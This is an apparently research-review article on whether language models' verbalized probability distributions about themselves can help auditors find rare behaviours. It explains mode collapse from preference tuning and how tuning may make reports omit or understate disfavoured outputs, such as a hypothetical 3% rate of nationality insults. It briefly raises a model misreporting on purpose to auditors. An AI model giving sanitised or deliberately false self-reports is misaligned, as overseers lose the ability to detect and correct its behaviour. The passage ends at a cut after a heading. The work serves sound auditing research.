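# How alignment training shapes the distributions a language model reports about itself

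## What it means for a model to report a distribution about itself

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers, and some kinds of answer appear only once in a hundred or a hundred thousand tries. Developers train their models to avoid certain answers. Auditors, who look for hidden or unintended behaviour in AI systems, want to know how often those answers still occur. They can ask the question many times and count, which is slow and tends to miss very rare answers. They can also ask the model once for a list of the answers it might give, with a probability for each. This takes little compute, but the training that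 made an answer rare may also have changed the list, because the same model writes it.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, repeatedly asked a model to name a US state and got California 95% of the time, Texas 4.8% and Ohio 0.2%. They also asked it for states together with their probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, those answers spread across all fifty states, in roughly the proportions in which the names occur in RedPajama, a large public collection of training text.

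A direct prompt asks for one answer and is repeated to see how the model behaves. A distribution prompt asks for several possible answers in one output, with a probability for each; the Verbalized Sampling prompt is the best-known example. The two prompts give different results for US states. The long list from the distribution prompt is a very inaccurate account of how the model answers, since 47 of the fifty states never came up under the direct prompt, though it reflects what people have written about US states fairly well.

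### How training narrows the answers

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given, whether or not the result is what the user wanted. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had received further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

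Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, produces part of that change by continuing the next-token training on examples of requests with good answers. Preference tuning then works on whole responses, which people, or models standing in for them, compare in pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets a similar effect from the comparisons without a reward model. Lambert points out that this kind of training also shows the model which responses to avoid. A disfavoured option is a response that the training penalises because it is harmful, biased or embarrassing.

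Preference tuning can make an answer far rarer than its support among raters would suggest. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an example with two answers, one preferred by 80% of raters and the other by 20%. The usual training objective includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum, the objective raises each answer's share of raters to the power 1/β. β is commonly set to 0.1, which makes this the tenth power, so a model that began evenly split ends up giving the minority answer about one time in a million. This narrowing of a tuned model's answers to one or a few typical ones is called mode collapse.

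The effect of tuning is less uniform in real models than in the calculation. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release the intermediate versions. They found that supervised fine-tuning alone had removed 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning in one line of models and 38% in another. Some of the lost diversity was in incorrect answers. On a set of programming tasks, only 38% of the drop remained when Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct programs. Lake, Choi and Durrett, in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, attribute most of the apparent drop to quality control and to longer answers that combine what the base model spread over several. Some tuned models even give answers that are more varied than the target, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse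 and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). Tuning therefore tends to narrow answers, but anyone relying on this tendency has to check that it holds for the model at hand.

### Behaviour and report

Write π for the behavioural distribution: the frequencies with which the model gives each kind of response to the direct prompt. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, define it exactly. Let P(y) be the probability that the model generates the text y, and let φ be a rule that sorts each text into an outcome. Then

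π(x) = Σ P(y), summed over every text y for which φ(y) = x.

Nobody can add up every possible text, so researchers estimate π with the procedure in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026), which is to run the prompt N times, map each response to an outcome, and count the outcomes. Two refusals in different words should usually count as one outcome. Without some such rule, nearly every long response would be its own outcome. For multiple-choice questions, a researcher with access to the token probabilities can read the probability of "A", "B" or "C" directly.

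Estimating a model's distribution by counting sampled responses can miss rare behaviours. A hundred samples will miss a behaviour with a frequency of 3% about one time in twenty, and one with a frequency of 0.1% about nine times in ten. To have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer behaviour even once, an auditor needs about 3,000 samples for a single prompt. Asking the model how often it would produce the behaviour is attractive because it could avoid this sampling.

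The reported distribution, q, is the text a model writes when a prompt asks it for a set of options and their probabilities. It is not a direct reading of the model's internal probabilities. When a model puts "0.12" beside a joke, it samples those digits token by token, as it did the joke. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, a list of k jokes is itself a draw from the model's output distribution, given a different prompt. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) make the same observation about written percentages in *Speak vs. Know*, noting that nothing ties them to the next-token probabilities that decide the model's answer.

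The numbers in q may therefore change when the model is asked again, which is a reason to average over trials. More important for an audit, preference tuning can also affect q, because it acts on the model's responses and a list is a response. Raters who mark down an answer containing a slur may well mark down a list that gives the same slur a probability of 0.03. Tuning can affect q even if training never included a prompt asking for a distribution, provided that the aversion to the slur carries over from ordinary answers to lists.

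### Four things a report can be right about

Prompts that ask a model for a distribution seldom specify whose probabilities it should report. The Verbalized Sampling instruction, for example, tells the model to sample at random from "the full distribution" without specifying which one. There are at least four candidates, and a report can closely match one but not another.

**The model's own behaviour.** Under this standard, a reported distribution q is a true self-report only if it matches the model's policy π, the rule by which the model produces its outputs. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines introspection as the ability to form accurate beliefs about one's own policy. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) gives a simple example of failure. It measured how often Llama 3.3 70B abandons a correct answer to an exam question when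 the user pushes back. The measured rate varied by subject, but the model's own estimate was 0% for every subject.

Zhang and colleagues target the base model's distribution because they want to recover the variety that tuning suppressed. They report recovering 66.8% of the base model's diversity in creative writing. That figure measures how much the answers differ from one another, so it does not show that the same answers come back with the same probabilities. An auditor who knew the base model's distribution perfectly would still know little about the tuned model, which may no longer give some of those answers.

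One standard for judging a model's report is the frequencies in its training text. The names of the fifty states are a clear example, because a researcher can count how often each appears in a corpus. These frequencies are close to the base model's distribution but not identical to it, because the base model's distribution also depends on the wording of the prompt.

Much of the research on written distributions comes from people who want to simulate survey respondents, so the distribution a model reports is that of a human population. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared models with the real answers of groups such as Republicans, Democrats or the residents of a given country, and scored the error from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). GPT-4's error was 0.229 when it wrote out percentages and 0.550 when the distribution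 was taken from its token probabilities, which is worse than the 0.363 from giving every option an equal share.

GPT-4 therefore described these groups far better than it imitated them, and people who call written distributions accurate usually mean this result. It doesn't show whether the model described itself. Liu and colleagues tested that directly on questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. When they asked three models to answer for a given country, the top answer in the written percentages differed from the top answer in the token probabilities on 37% of questions. The mismatch was similar when no country was named, at 32% to 44% of questions depending on the model. Written distributions can also match people's answers just because the two have a similar shape. Mongolia was the second-best fit among 66 countries and regions for one model's written distributions,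 although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolian opinion being spread almost evenly across the possible answers, as written distributions also tend to be.

### Three ways for a report to fail an auditor

Suppose a user asks a model for help with a letter of complaint to a landlord with a foreign name. In 90% of samples, the model writes a civil letter. In 7%, it hedges and advises the user to see a lawyer. In 3%, it adds an insult about the landlord's nationality. An auditor who does not know these figures gives the model a distribution prompt.

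If the model refuses to produce a list, the auditor knows that she has learned nothing about the 3% and can try something else.

The model might produce a list without the insult. This is omission, which means leaving out an option that the model does sometimes produce. A list of five answers must leave something out, and a rare answer is a natural one to drop, so omission is suspicious when the list includes harmless answers that are even rarer than the insult.

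The auditor might instead get a sanitised spread, which looks varied but contains only acceptable options or gives the disfavoured ones too little probability. An example would be five acceptable letters whose tones range from icy to cordial. For an audit, this is worse than a refusal, because a standard measure of diversity would give the list a high score and nothing in the report itself would prompt a second look.

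### Measuring the gap

Researchers mostly compare distributions with one of two measures. Total variation distance (TV), the error score in the survey comparison above, is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(π, q) = ½ Σ |π(x) − q(x)|.

As Arabi and colleagues explain it, TV is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of outcomes. KL divergence measures how badly one distribution predicts another:

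KL(π‖q) = Σ π(x) log( π(x) / q(x) ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖q) is the average extra surprise of someone who expects q and observes outcomes drawn from π. It is infinite if q assigns zero probability to an outcome that can occur under π.

For the landlord letter, π is 0.90 for complying, 0.07 for hedging and 0.03 for the disfavoured option. The table compares three possible reports with π and gives KL in nats.

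| | Comply | Hedge | Disfavoured | TV | KL(π‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (π) | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Report that omits the insult | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | infinite |
| Report that gives it one in a thousand | 0.949 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.08 |
| Report that keeps it and overstates hedging | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The report that omits the insult has a total variation distance (TV) of only ½ (0.05 + 0.02 + 0.03) = 0.05 from the model's actual distribution. The report that gives the insult's probability exactly but misstates those of the harmless options has the same TV. TV weights errors in probability equally, whichever behaviour they concern, so omitting a rarer behaviour adds less to the distance. Because audits are largely about rare behaviours, the average TV across many prompts can be low even if the report leaves out everything the auditor was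 looking for.

KL divergence reveals the omission in only one direction. KL(π‖q) is infinite because the report gives zero probability to something the model does, but KL(q‖π) is only 0.03 because everything in the report does occur. Even KL(π‖q) becomes small if the model reports a token probability for the behaviour. Reporting 0.001 where the truth is 0.03 lowers it to 0.08, though the report still understates the behaviour thirtyfold. Whatever summary a study uses, the figures in the disfavoured column are the ones to check.

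Whether auditors can use distribution prompts then depends on three questions. The first is whether preference tuning shapes q as well as π, and in particular whether it leads the model to omit disfavoured options from its report. The second is whether reports remain evidence if developers train models to make them accurate or varied, since a measure that becomes a target tends to stop measuring what people chose it for (Goodhart's law). The third is whether a model could misreport on purpose because of what it expects the auditor to do with a true distribution.

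## What the theory of preference tuning predicts for reported distributions

Zhang and colleagues published the Verbalized Sampling prompt with a theory of why it works. They argue that preference tuning narrows a model's answers because raters like typical text, and that a prompt that asks for a distribution avoids this because the most typical answer to it is a varied list. Both claims assume that the possible answers are equally good. Auditors care about answers that raters consider worse, and the same mathematics predicts that a tuned model's report will tend to leave those answers out.

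### Raters prefer typical text

Earlier explanations mostly attributed mode collapse to the training algorithm. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), for example, showed that when the starting model favours one of two answers by 99 to 1, the tuned model can discard the other altogether, even if some raters want it.

Zhang and colleagues locate a cause in the data. They draw on psychological findings such as the mere-exposure effect (people come to like what they have met before) and processing fluency (text that is easy to read seems truer), and they call the resulting preference typicality bias. Their model of the reward for a response y to a prompt x is

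r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

The term r_true is the response's true usefulness. The base model's probability for the response, π_ref(y | x), is a proxy for how typical the response is, and α is the weight raters put on typicality. The noise term ε(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which one raters prefer.

To test whether α is above zero, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the base model's probabilities predicted which response was rated more helpful. They fitted the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons in which the probability that y is preferred to y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). They estimated α as 0.57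 with Llama 3.1 405B Base as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. On all 28,283 pairs, with correctness as a control variable, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

However, a clear, well-organised answer may be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one that is equally correct, and the fit would then attribute some of the effect of clarity to typicality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) cites earlier findings that the length and style of a response also affect preference labels, and α could absorb some of these effects too. In four more preference datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that five smaller base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. That comparison did not control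 for correctness, because most of the datasets lack separate ratings for it, so some of the excess over 50% may reflect better answers. The HelpSteer result is stronger evidence and makes a positive α likely, but it does not establish its size.

If raters have this bias, collecting more comparisons will not remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that even a reward model that estimates people's preferences perfectly will reproduce the bias.

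### How the bias sharpens the answers

In symbols, RLHF maximises the reward less the β-weighted penalty:

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π‖π_ref).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. For a single prompt, one differentiates the objective with respect to π(y), adding a multiplier λ that makes the probabilities sum to one, and sets the result to zero:

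r(y) − β (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant. The optimal policy, π_opt, is therefore proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). Each response keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Zhang and colleagues then insert their reward. Since exp((α/β) log π_ref) is π_ref raised to the power α/β, the result is

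π_opt(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

When several responses are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their relative odds. Because γ is greater than 1 for any positive α, it makes the responses that the base model already favored even more likely relative to the others.

If the base model gives two equally useful answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the odds are 1.5. With α = 0.57 and β = 1, γ is 1.57. The odds then become 1.9, and the probabilities become about 0.65 and 0.35. With β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, so the odds become 15 and the probabilities about 0.94 and 0.06. A weak preference for typical text can therefore produce near-collapse if the penalty for diverging from the base model is small.

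These figures illustrate the mechanism but are poor predictions for long answers. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but their formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is the same only when the answer is one token long. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for an answer of L tokens is 1 + α/(βL). For a hundred tokens and β = 0.1, the exponent is about 1.06, which would move the 0.6/0.4 split only to 0.61/0.39.

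Tuning can also narrow answers without any typicality bias. GX-Chen, Prakash, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same optimum and show that two responses with equal rewards keep their base odds, however small β is, while a small difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. In the example above, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.1 would turn 0.6/0.4 into 0.80/0.20 even with no typicality bias (α = 0). *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward itself. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) describes a feedback loop in training on problems with checkable answers. A correct solution with a small early lead is sampled more often, so training reinforces it more often,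 and its lead grows even though every correct solution earns the same reward.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for an even spread over several options, instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases the favourite led by more than 14 in log-odds, or over a million to one. Typicality bias alone could not produce that lead from even odds, because raising even odds to the power γ leaves them even. At γ = 6.7, the base model would already have to prefer the option by about 8 to 1. Either the base models were already far from even or there was another cause, and the paper attributes the collapse to instruction tuning. That fits the early losses that Karouzos and colleagues measured in Olmo 3.

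The cause of collapse affects which answer comes to dominate. Typicality bias favours the answer that was most probable under the base model, whereas the feedback loop can favour whichever answer became more probable early in training. The theory of distribution prompts assumes that the base model's most probable answer dominates.

### Why a distribution prompt might bring the variety back

Zhang and colleagues summarise their explanation by saying that different prompts collapse to different modes, where a mode is the most probable response. In the appendix, they assume complete collapse, so that the tuned model always answers a prompt with the base model's most probable response to it.

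A tuned model with no randomness left always tells the same joke when asked for one joke about coffee. When asked for five, it always writes the same list, and a user who picks one at random gets each joke with probability 1/5. When asked for jokes with their probabilities, it still always writes the same text, but the user can now draw each joke with the probability written beside it. If those probabilities match the base model's probabilities for single jokes, the user's draws follow the base model's distribution exactly. A plain list cannot do this because it doesn't show which jokes are more common.

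The proof shows that a list can match the base model's distribution, but not that the list a model writes will match it. Zhang and colleagues set each written probability equal to the base model's and acknowledge that this amounts to choosing how good the tuned model is. They add that if every written probability is within some error of the correct value, the probabilities of the user's draws are within the same error. This limits the effect of inaccurate numbers but gives no reason to expect accurate ones. The list with the highest probability under the base model might contain the right jokes with invented numbers.

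The proof also assumes that the list is as long as the set of all possible responses, but the usual Verbalized Sampling prompt asks for only five. If five jokes account for 10% of the base model's probability, the list's total variation distance from the base distribution is at least 0.9, whatever probabilities the model reports for them. The US-states question avoids this problem because a model can list all fifty. People also write about states often, so the training text provides a rough guide to their frequencies, whereas it has no comparable record of how often a particular tuned model insults landlords.

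The argument recovers the base model's distribution at best, so an auditor has to hope that the report at least includes the options that tuning made rare. Whether it does depends on what happens when some options are better than others.

### What the formula implies for disfavoured options

Zhang and colleagues do not apply their formula to this case, but it needs only one more step, because the reward model scores a list as a whole. Consider two lists that are equally typical and useful, except that one contains a disfavoured option and the reward model takes off c points for it. In the optimum each list's probability carries the factor exp(r/β), so the penalty multiplies the odds of the offending list by

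exp(−c/β).

If the same penalty applies to every list containing the option, the odds that a list includes it are also multiplied by this factor. With c = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the factor is exp(−3), or about 0.05, even though the penalty is mild. In the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.3 means that raters pick the list without the option only 57% of the time. With β = 1 the factor would be 0.74, so the prediction depends heavily on β, which controls how far training lets the model move from its starting point.

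In the landlord example, suppose that half of the base model's lists include a letter with an insult. After tuning with the stronger setting, about one list in 21 does. An auditor who asks for a single list will probably see five civil letters, and one who asks for ten lists has only a 38% chance of seeing the insult. If the tuned model insults the landlord in 3% of its actual letters, and each list that includes the insult correctly gives it a probability of 0.03, the average reported probability across all lists is about 0.0014. The reports understate the insult about twentyfold on average because most lists omit it.

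The penalty does not affect differences among the civil letters. If raters like a list with several tones at least as much as five versions of the same letter, tuning does not reward removing the variety. Under these assumptions, the theory predicts that the model will report a list that varies in tone but leaves out uncivil letters.

Real lists with a disfavoured option will not all lose the same number of points. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a more general result to explain why tuned models agree with users' false beliefs. The result covers any yes-or-no property of a response. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's responses that have the property, and m₀ the average over those that lack it. The result implies that tuning multiplies the odds of the property by m₁/m₀. Because the exponential gives most weight to high rewards,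 a few high-scoring responses can dominate either average.

Suppose 95% of the lists that include the insult present it without comment and lose 0.3 points, while 5% label it as something the model should never write and lose nothing. At β = 0.1, the odds that a list includes the insult fall to about a tenth of their old value, instead of the twentieth expected if every such list lost 0.3 points. Among the lists that still include it, the share with the label rises from 5% to 51%. The penalty may also depend on the number written beside the insult. If a list loses 0.3 points for stating 3% but only 0.1 for stating 0.1%, tuning raises the odds of the lower figure relative to the higher one about sevenfold, so an auditor who finds the insult is more likely to see a reassuringly low number beside it.

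None of this reduces the probability of inclusion to zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to everything the starting model could produce, so an auditor who collects enough lists should eventually see the option. Training may still make the omission hard to undo. For tasks with checkable answers, *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* shows that as a solution becomes rare, both its chance of appearing in the training samples and its expected effect on the model's weights approach zero. If the same applies to lists, a developer who later decided to reward complete reports would have few examples to reward.

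The sign of c is also an open question. A user who asks for the full distribution is asking for the unpleasant options too, and a reward model may reward including them. If the reward for a complete list exceeds the penalty for the insult, c is negative and tuning makes inclusion more likely. The theory therefore predicts omission only if raters, or a reward model, mark down an offensive item even when it is part of an honest answer.

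### Does tuning reach distribution prompts?

The derivation treats each prompt separately, as if training could choose the best distribution of responses for every prompt without affecting any other. Shapira and colleagues call this an idealised problem. Real training averages the reward over the prompts in its dataset. These are mainly ordinary requests, and probably few ask for a set of answers with probabilities. If a prompt never occurs in training, the objective has the same value whether the model would answer it with a complete list or a sanitised one. Training can then affect the answer only through generalisation, because the same weights produce every response, and the effect may be weaker than the formula suggests.

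The table shows how the result in the landlord example depends on the share of the penalty that carries over from ordinary answers to lists. Half of the base model's lists include the insult, and c = 0.3 and β = 0.1 throughout.

| Share of the penalty that carries over | Factor on the odds of inclusion | Lists that include the insult |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | 5% |
| Half | 0.22 | 18% |
| A tenth | 0.74 | 43% |
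| None | 1 | 50% |

Half the penalty would still remove most of the insults, because the effect is exponential. A tenth of it would leave the lists nearly as informative as the base model's.

Even on the prompts in the dataset, a network may not reach the ideal optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models in which each token depends only on the one before to produce valid outputs. With β = 0.02, 99.6% of the outputs were valid, but their average total variation distance from the target distribution was 0.70. A model of the same kind could get within 0.36, so training narrowed the outputs more than the model's limits required. These models are far simpler than a language model, but they show that the formula can understate the narrowing as well as overstate it.

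The objection about generalisation also applies to the argument for distribution prompts. Zhang and colleagues assume that the tuned model has collapsed on distribution prompts too, because they take collapse to be independent of the prompt. If tuning hardly affects these prompts, that assumption is false, and the lists could be varied for the simpler reason that the model still behaves much like the base model on them. This reading fits better with the abstract of the ICML version, where Zhang and colleagues write that asking for a distribution relieves the pressure to give one typical answer.

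The two explanations predict the same results for harmless questions but different results for an audit. If the model has collapsed on the distribution prompt, repeating the prompt should produce nearly the same list each time, and almost all of the lists should omit an option that the reward model penalises. If tuning has mostly not affected its answers to that prompt, the lists should vary between runs and include disfavoured options about as often as the base model's lists do. Some aversions do carry over, since the models that Zhang and colleagues tested refused harmful requests almost as often under the distribution prompt as under the direct one. But those requests name the harm, whereas a request for letters to a landlord doesn't mention insults, so any insult would have to come from the model.

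## Experiments on harmless questions: reports are wider than behaviour

Much of the evidence on distribution prompts comes from questions with no objectionable answers, such as naming a US state, rolling a die or estimating how Americans answered a survey. These questions show how far a model's report can differ from its behaviour when training has given the model no particular reason to omit any answer, but they can't show whether tuning removes disfavoured options from a report.

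### States, lists and dice

For the US states, Zhang and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 0.12 between Claude 4 Sonnet's averaged report and the corpus frequencies. Total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence (Pinsker's inequality), so the report was within 0.25 of the corpus. The direct answers were further away. California is the second most mentioned state in the corpus, after New York (probably because New York is also a city), so it has at most half of the mentions. A model that answers California 95% of the time is therefore at least 0.45 from the corpus. The real distance is probably much larger, since fifty states share the mentions.

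The order of the states is also relevant to the theory of collapse, in which a tuned model settles on the base model's most probable answer. New York is more common than California in the corpus, but the tuned model answers California when prompted directly. The theory could still be right if California is the base model's most probable answer when asked for a state. That is plausible, because most mentions of New York do not answer such a question, but if so, corpus frequencies are an imperfect proxy for the base model's answer probabilities.

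Zhang and colleagues extended the test to forty questions of this kind, each with at least twenty correct answers. They collected 100 answers per question, either one at a time or in lists of twenty, and averaged the results over eight models. They measured coverage, the share of the correct answers that came up at least once.

| Prompt | KL from corpus frequencies | Coverage | Share of answers that were correct |
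|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 14.43 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Plain list | 4.27 | 0.64 | 96% |
| List with probabilities | 3.50 | 0.67 | 96% |

These figures count how often each answer appeared and ignore the probabilities given with the answers, so they do not test the reported probabilities. The plain list has no probabilities, yet it accounts for 93% of the fall in KL and 95% of the rise in coverage. Some of this comes from the format, because a list seldom repeats an answer. Five identical lists of twenty different states would give a coverage of 0.40 for the fifty states, even though the model's output never varied. The KL values also need care, because the direct prompt missed most of the correct answers, which should make its KL infinite. The 14.43 presumably depends on a small probability that the calculation substitutes for zero.

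Dice give a cleaner test because the correct distribution is known. Zhang and colleagues collected 600 rolls with each method. The average KL divergence from a fair die was 0.926 for single rolls, 0.058 for plain lists of five and 0.027 for lists with probabilities. (A model that always rolled the same number would score 1.79.) Gemini 2.5 Pro's single rolls included 297 rolls of 4, 224 of 5, one of 6 and none of 1.

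In its 120 plain lists, four of the six die faces came up exactly 120 times each, another came up 117 times and the last came up 3 times. These are the counts one would expect if each list contained five different faces and nearly always left out the same one. Nobody disapproves of any face of a die, so disapproval is unlikely to explain the omission. A collapsed model may drop the same thing from every short list, and an auditor who finds a consistent omission still has to rule out this explanation. Asking for probabilities as well removed most of the problem here, and every face then came up between 70 and 120 times.

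### When the prompt already contains the distribution

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* first asked each model 200 times, in separate calls, for a uniform random integer from 1 to 100. A true random generator would produce about 87 different numbers in 200 draws.

| Model | Favourite number | Share of calls | Different numbers given |
|---|---|---|---|
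| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |

The collapse is severe in most of these models, but GPT-5.4 comes fairly close to spreading its answers. The most common answer also differs between models, which will matter for deciding what a report describes.

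The main experiment in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* gave GPT-4o one of five target distributions in the prompt, such as A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and compared ten ways of getting the model to follow it. Eight of the ten asked for one sample per call, including a plain request, a warning about the model's bias, a statement of the frequencies it had produced, and twenty worked examples. Averaged over the targets, the TV from the target was at least 0.43 for all eight. For the 70/30 target, the plain request produced A in all 200 calls. When the researchers swapped the two probabilities, it produced B every time, so the instruction affected the model's answer, but only as a hint about which answer was best.

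One of the eight prompts explains a standard algorithm, in which the model draws a random number between 0 and 1 and answers A if the number is below 0.7. This doesn't solve the problem, because the model still has to produce the random number. On the 70/30 target, GPT-4o's numbers ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, all below 0.7, so the algorithm gave A every time.

The other two prompts asked for a description in a single output, either as a list of twenty samples or as written probabilities. Both came within 0.03 of the target on average. The paper uses this as evidence that a model can describe a distribution it cannot sample from, but the model only had to repeat the figures 0.7 and 0.3 from its prompt. The researchers then drew 200 samples from the written probabilities with a random number generator and compared those with the target. That step alone produces errors of the reported size. On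 average, 200 draws from five equally likely options miss an even split by 0.056, and the measured error on that target was 0.045. The result therefore shows that GPT-4o can copy a distribution from its prompt, but not whether it can describe one that nobody has given it.

The lists are more informative, because the prompt fixed the proportions but left the order open. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ten separate lists put their items in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.97 on every target. For the fair coin, GPT-4o alternated heads and tails. Shortening the list to one item brought the failure back in full. The model was evidently writing one fixed text with the right proportions rather than making twenty separate draws.

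The fixed order suggests that tuned models also collapse on list prompts, as Zhang and colleagues assume, rather than being hardly affected by tuning there. This evidence is weak because a base model might also alternate heads and tails when a prompt asks for a fair coin.

### Describing the public and imitating it

Survey questions avoid the objection about copying because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* used 100 questions the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. In persona sampling, the usual way of simulating a survey, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 invented respondents, each with a specified race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers had a total variation distance (TV) of 0.46 from the real survey results. When GPT-4o was instead asked once for the distribution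 of Americans' answers, the distance was 0.22.

Persona sampling had an error of 0.48 even when the researchers matched the personas to the demographics of the people who had answered each question, so badly chosen personas do not explain the difference. The problem was that each persona's answers varied too little. In a smaller test with 50 calls for each pairing of persona and question, 57% of the pairings got the same answer every time. The description's advantage also extended beyond topics that the model knew well. On the 25 questions where the description was least accurate, its error was 0.34, against 0.49 for persona sampling.

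Meister and colleagues had named this pattern in 2024, calling it the knowledge-to-simulation gap. They compared two ways for a model to express a group's opinions in one output, which were to write percentages or to write a string of 30 sampled answers such as ABBBA. The gap is

(error of the string ÷ error of the percentages) − 1.

For GPT-4 the errors were 0.278 and 0.229, a gap of 21%. Across five models, the gap ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 44% for Claude 3 Opus. Part of this gap arises because thirty draws can't reproduce most distributions exactly. Even perfect sampling from the true survey results would leave an error of 0.115.

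The model also writes a string of sampled answers in a single response, much as it writes a list of coin flips, so the gap Meister and colleagues define compares two kinds of report. The gap between report and behaviour is larger. The error of GPT-4's token probabilities, which determine its answer when someone asks once, was 140% higher than the error of the percentages it reported.

Recent evidence from newer models supports one half of this pattern, that sampled answers vary too little. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) evaluated twenty models on data from economic games and personality surveys. General-purpose models predicted a population's average response better than models trained on behavioural data did, but they tended to underestimate how much people differ. Huang and colleagues built the predicted distributions from separate predictions about individuals, so the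 result concerns sampling and does not show whether the same models would have described the populations more accurately.

### Accurate about the world, false about the model

As evidence about the models themselves, the survey results are weak, and the same data show why.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that the open model Qwen3-8B's description of the American public's answers was 0.24 from the survey and 0.51 from the model's own pooled persona answers. For Qwen2.5-7B the distances were 0.24 and 0.56, though on somewhat different sets of questions. Each model therefore described the public about twice as accurately as it described its own imitation of that public. This is not quite a test of self-report, because the model was asked for the public's answers and was playing a part when it gave its own, but an auditor who used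 the description to predict the model's output would have been badly wrong.

Meister and colleagues also asked crowd workers to estimate how groups such as Democrats or Republicans had answered. The workers' error was 0.250, and GPT-4's on the same two datasets was 0.204. We would not treat a worker's estimate of Republican opinion as a report of the worker's own views, and we have no better reason to treat GPT-4's estimate as a report of its own.

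Zhang and colleagues' dice counts allow a comparison of report and behaviour within one model and one task. The rolls that Gemini 2.5 Pro listed under the distribution prompt were about 0.06 from a fair die. Its single rolls were 0.54 from a fair die, so the report was at least 0.47 from the behaviour. A true self-report, which would serve an auditor well but someone who wanted dice rolls poorly, would have been something like "four about half the time, five more than a third, one and six almost never".

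The random integers raise the same conflict. An accurate self-report from GPT-4o would be "42, about 78%", followed by a handful of other numbers. If it wrote 1% beside each number from 1 to 100, it would describe the requested distribution perfectly, but the report would be at least 0.85 from its measured behaviour because 85 of the numbers never came up. The paper did not use a distribution prompt for this question, so it is unknown which report GPT-4o would give.

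A report that is wider than the model's behaviour misleads an auditor by raising false alarms. The report on US states leaves nothing out, but it includes 47 states that the direct prompt never produced. If a distribution prompt gets a model to list what people in general write, its list for a letter to a landlord may include an insult even if the model never writes one. A disfavoured option in a report would then be weak evidence that the model produces it.

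### Hidden variety or a different subject

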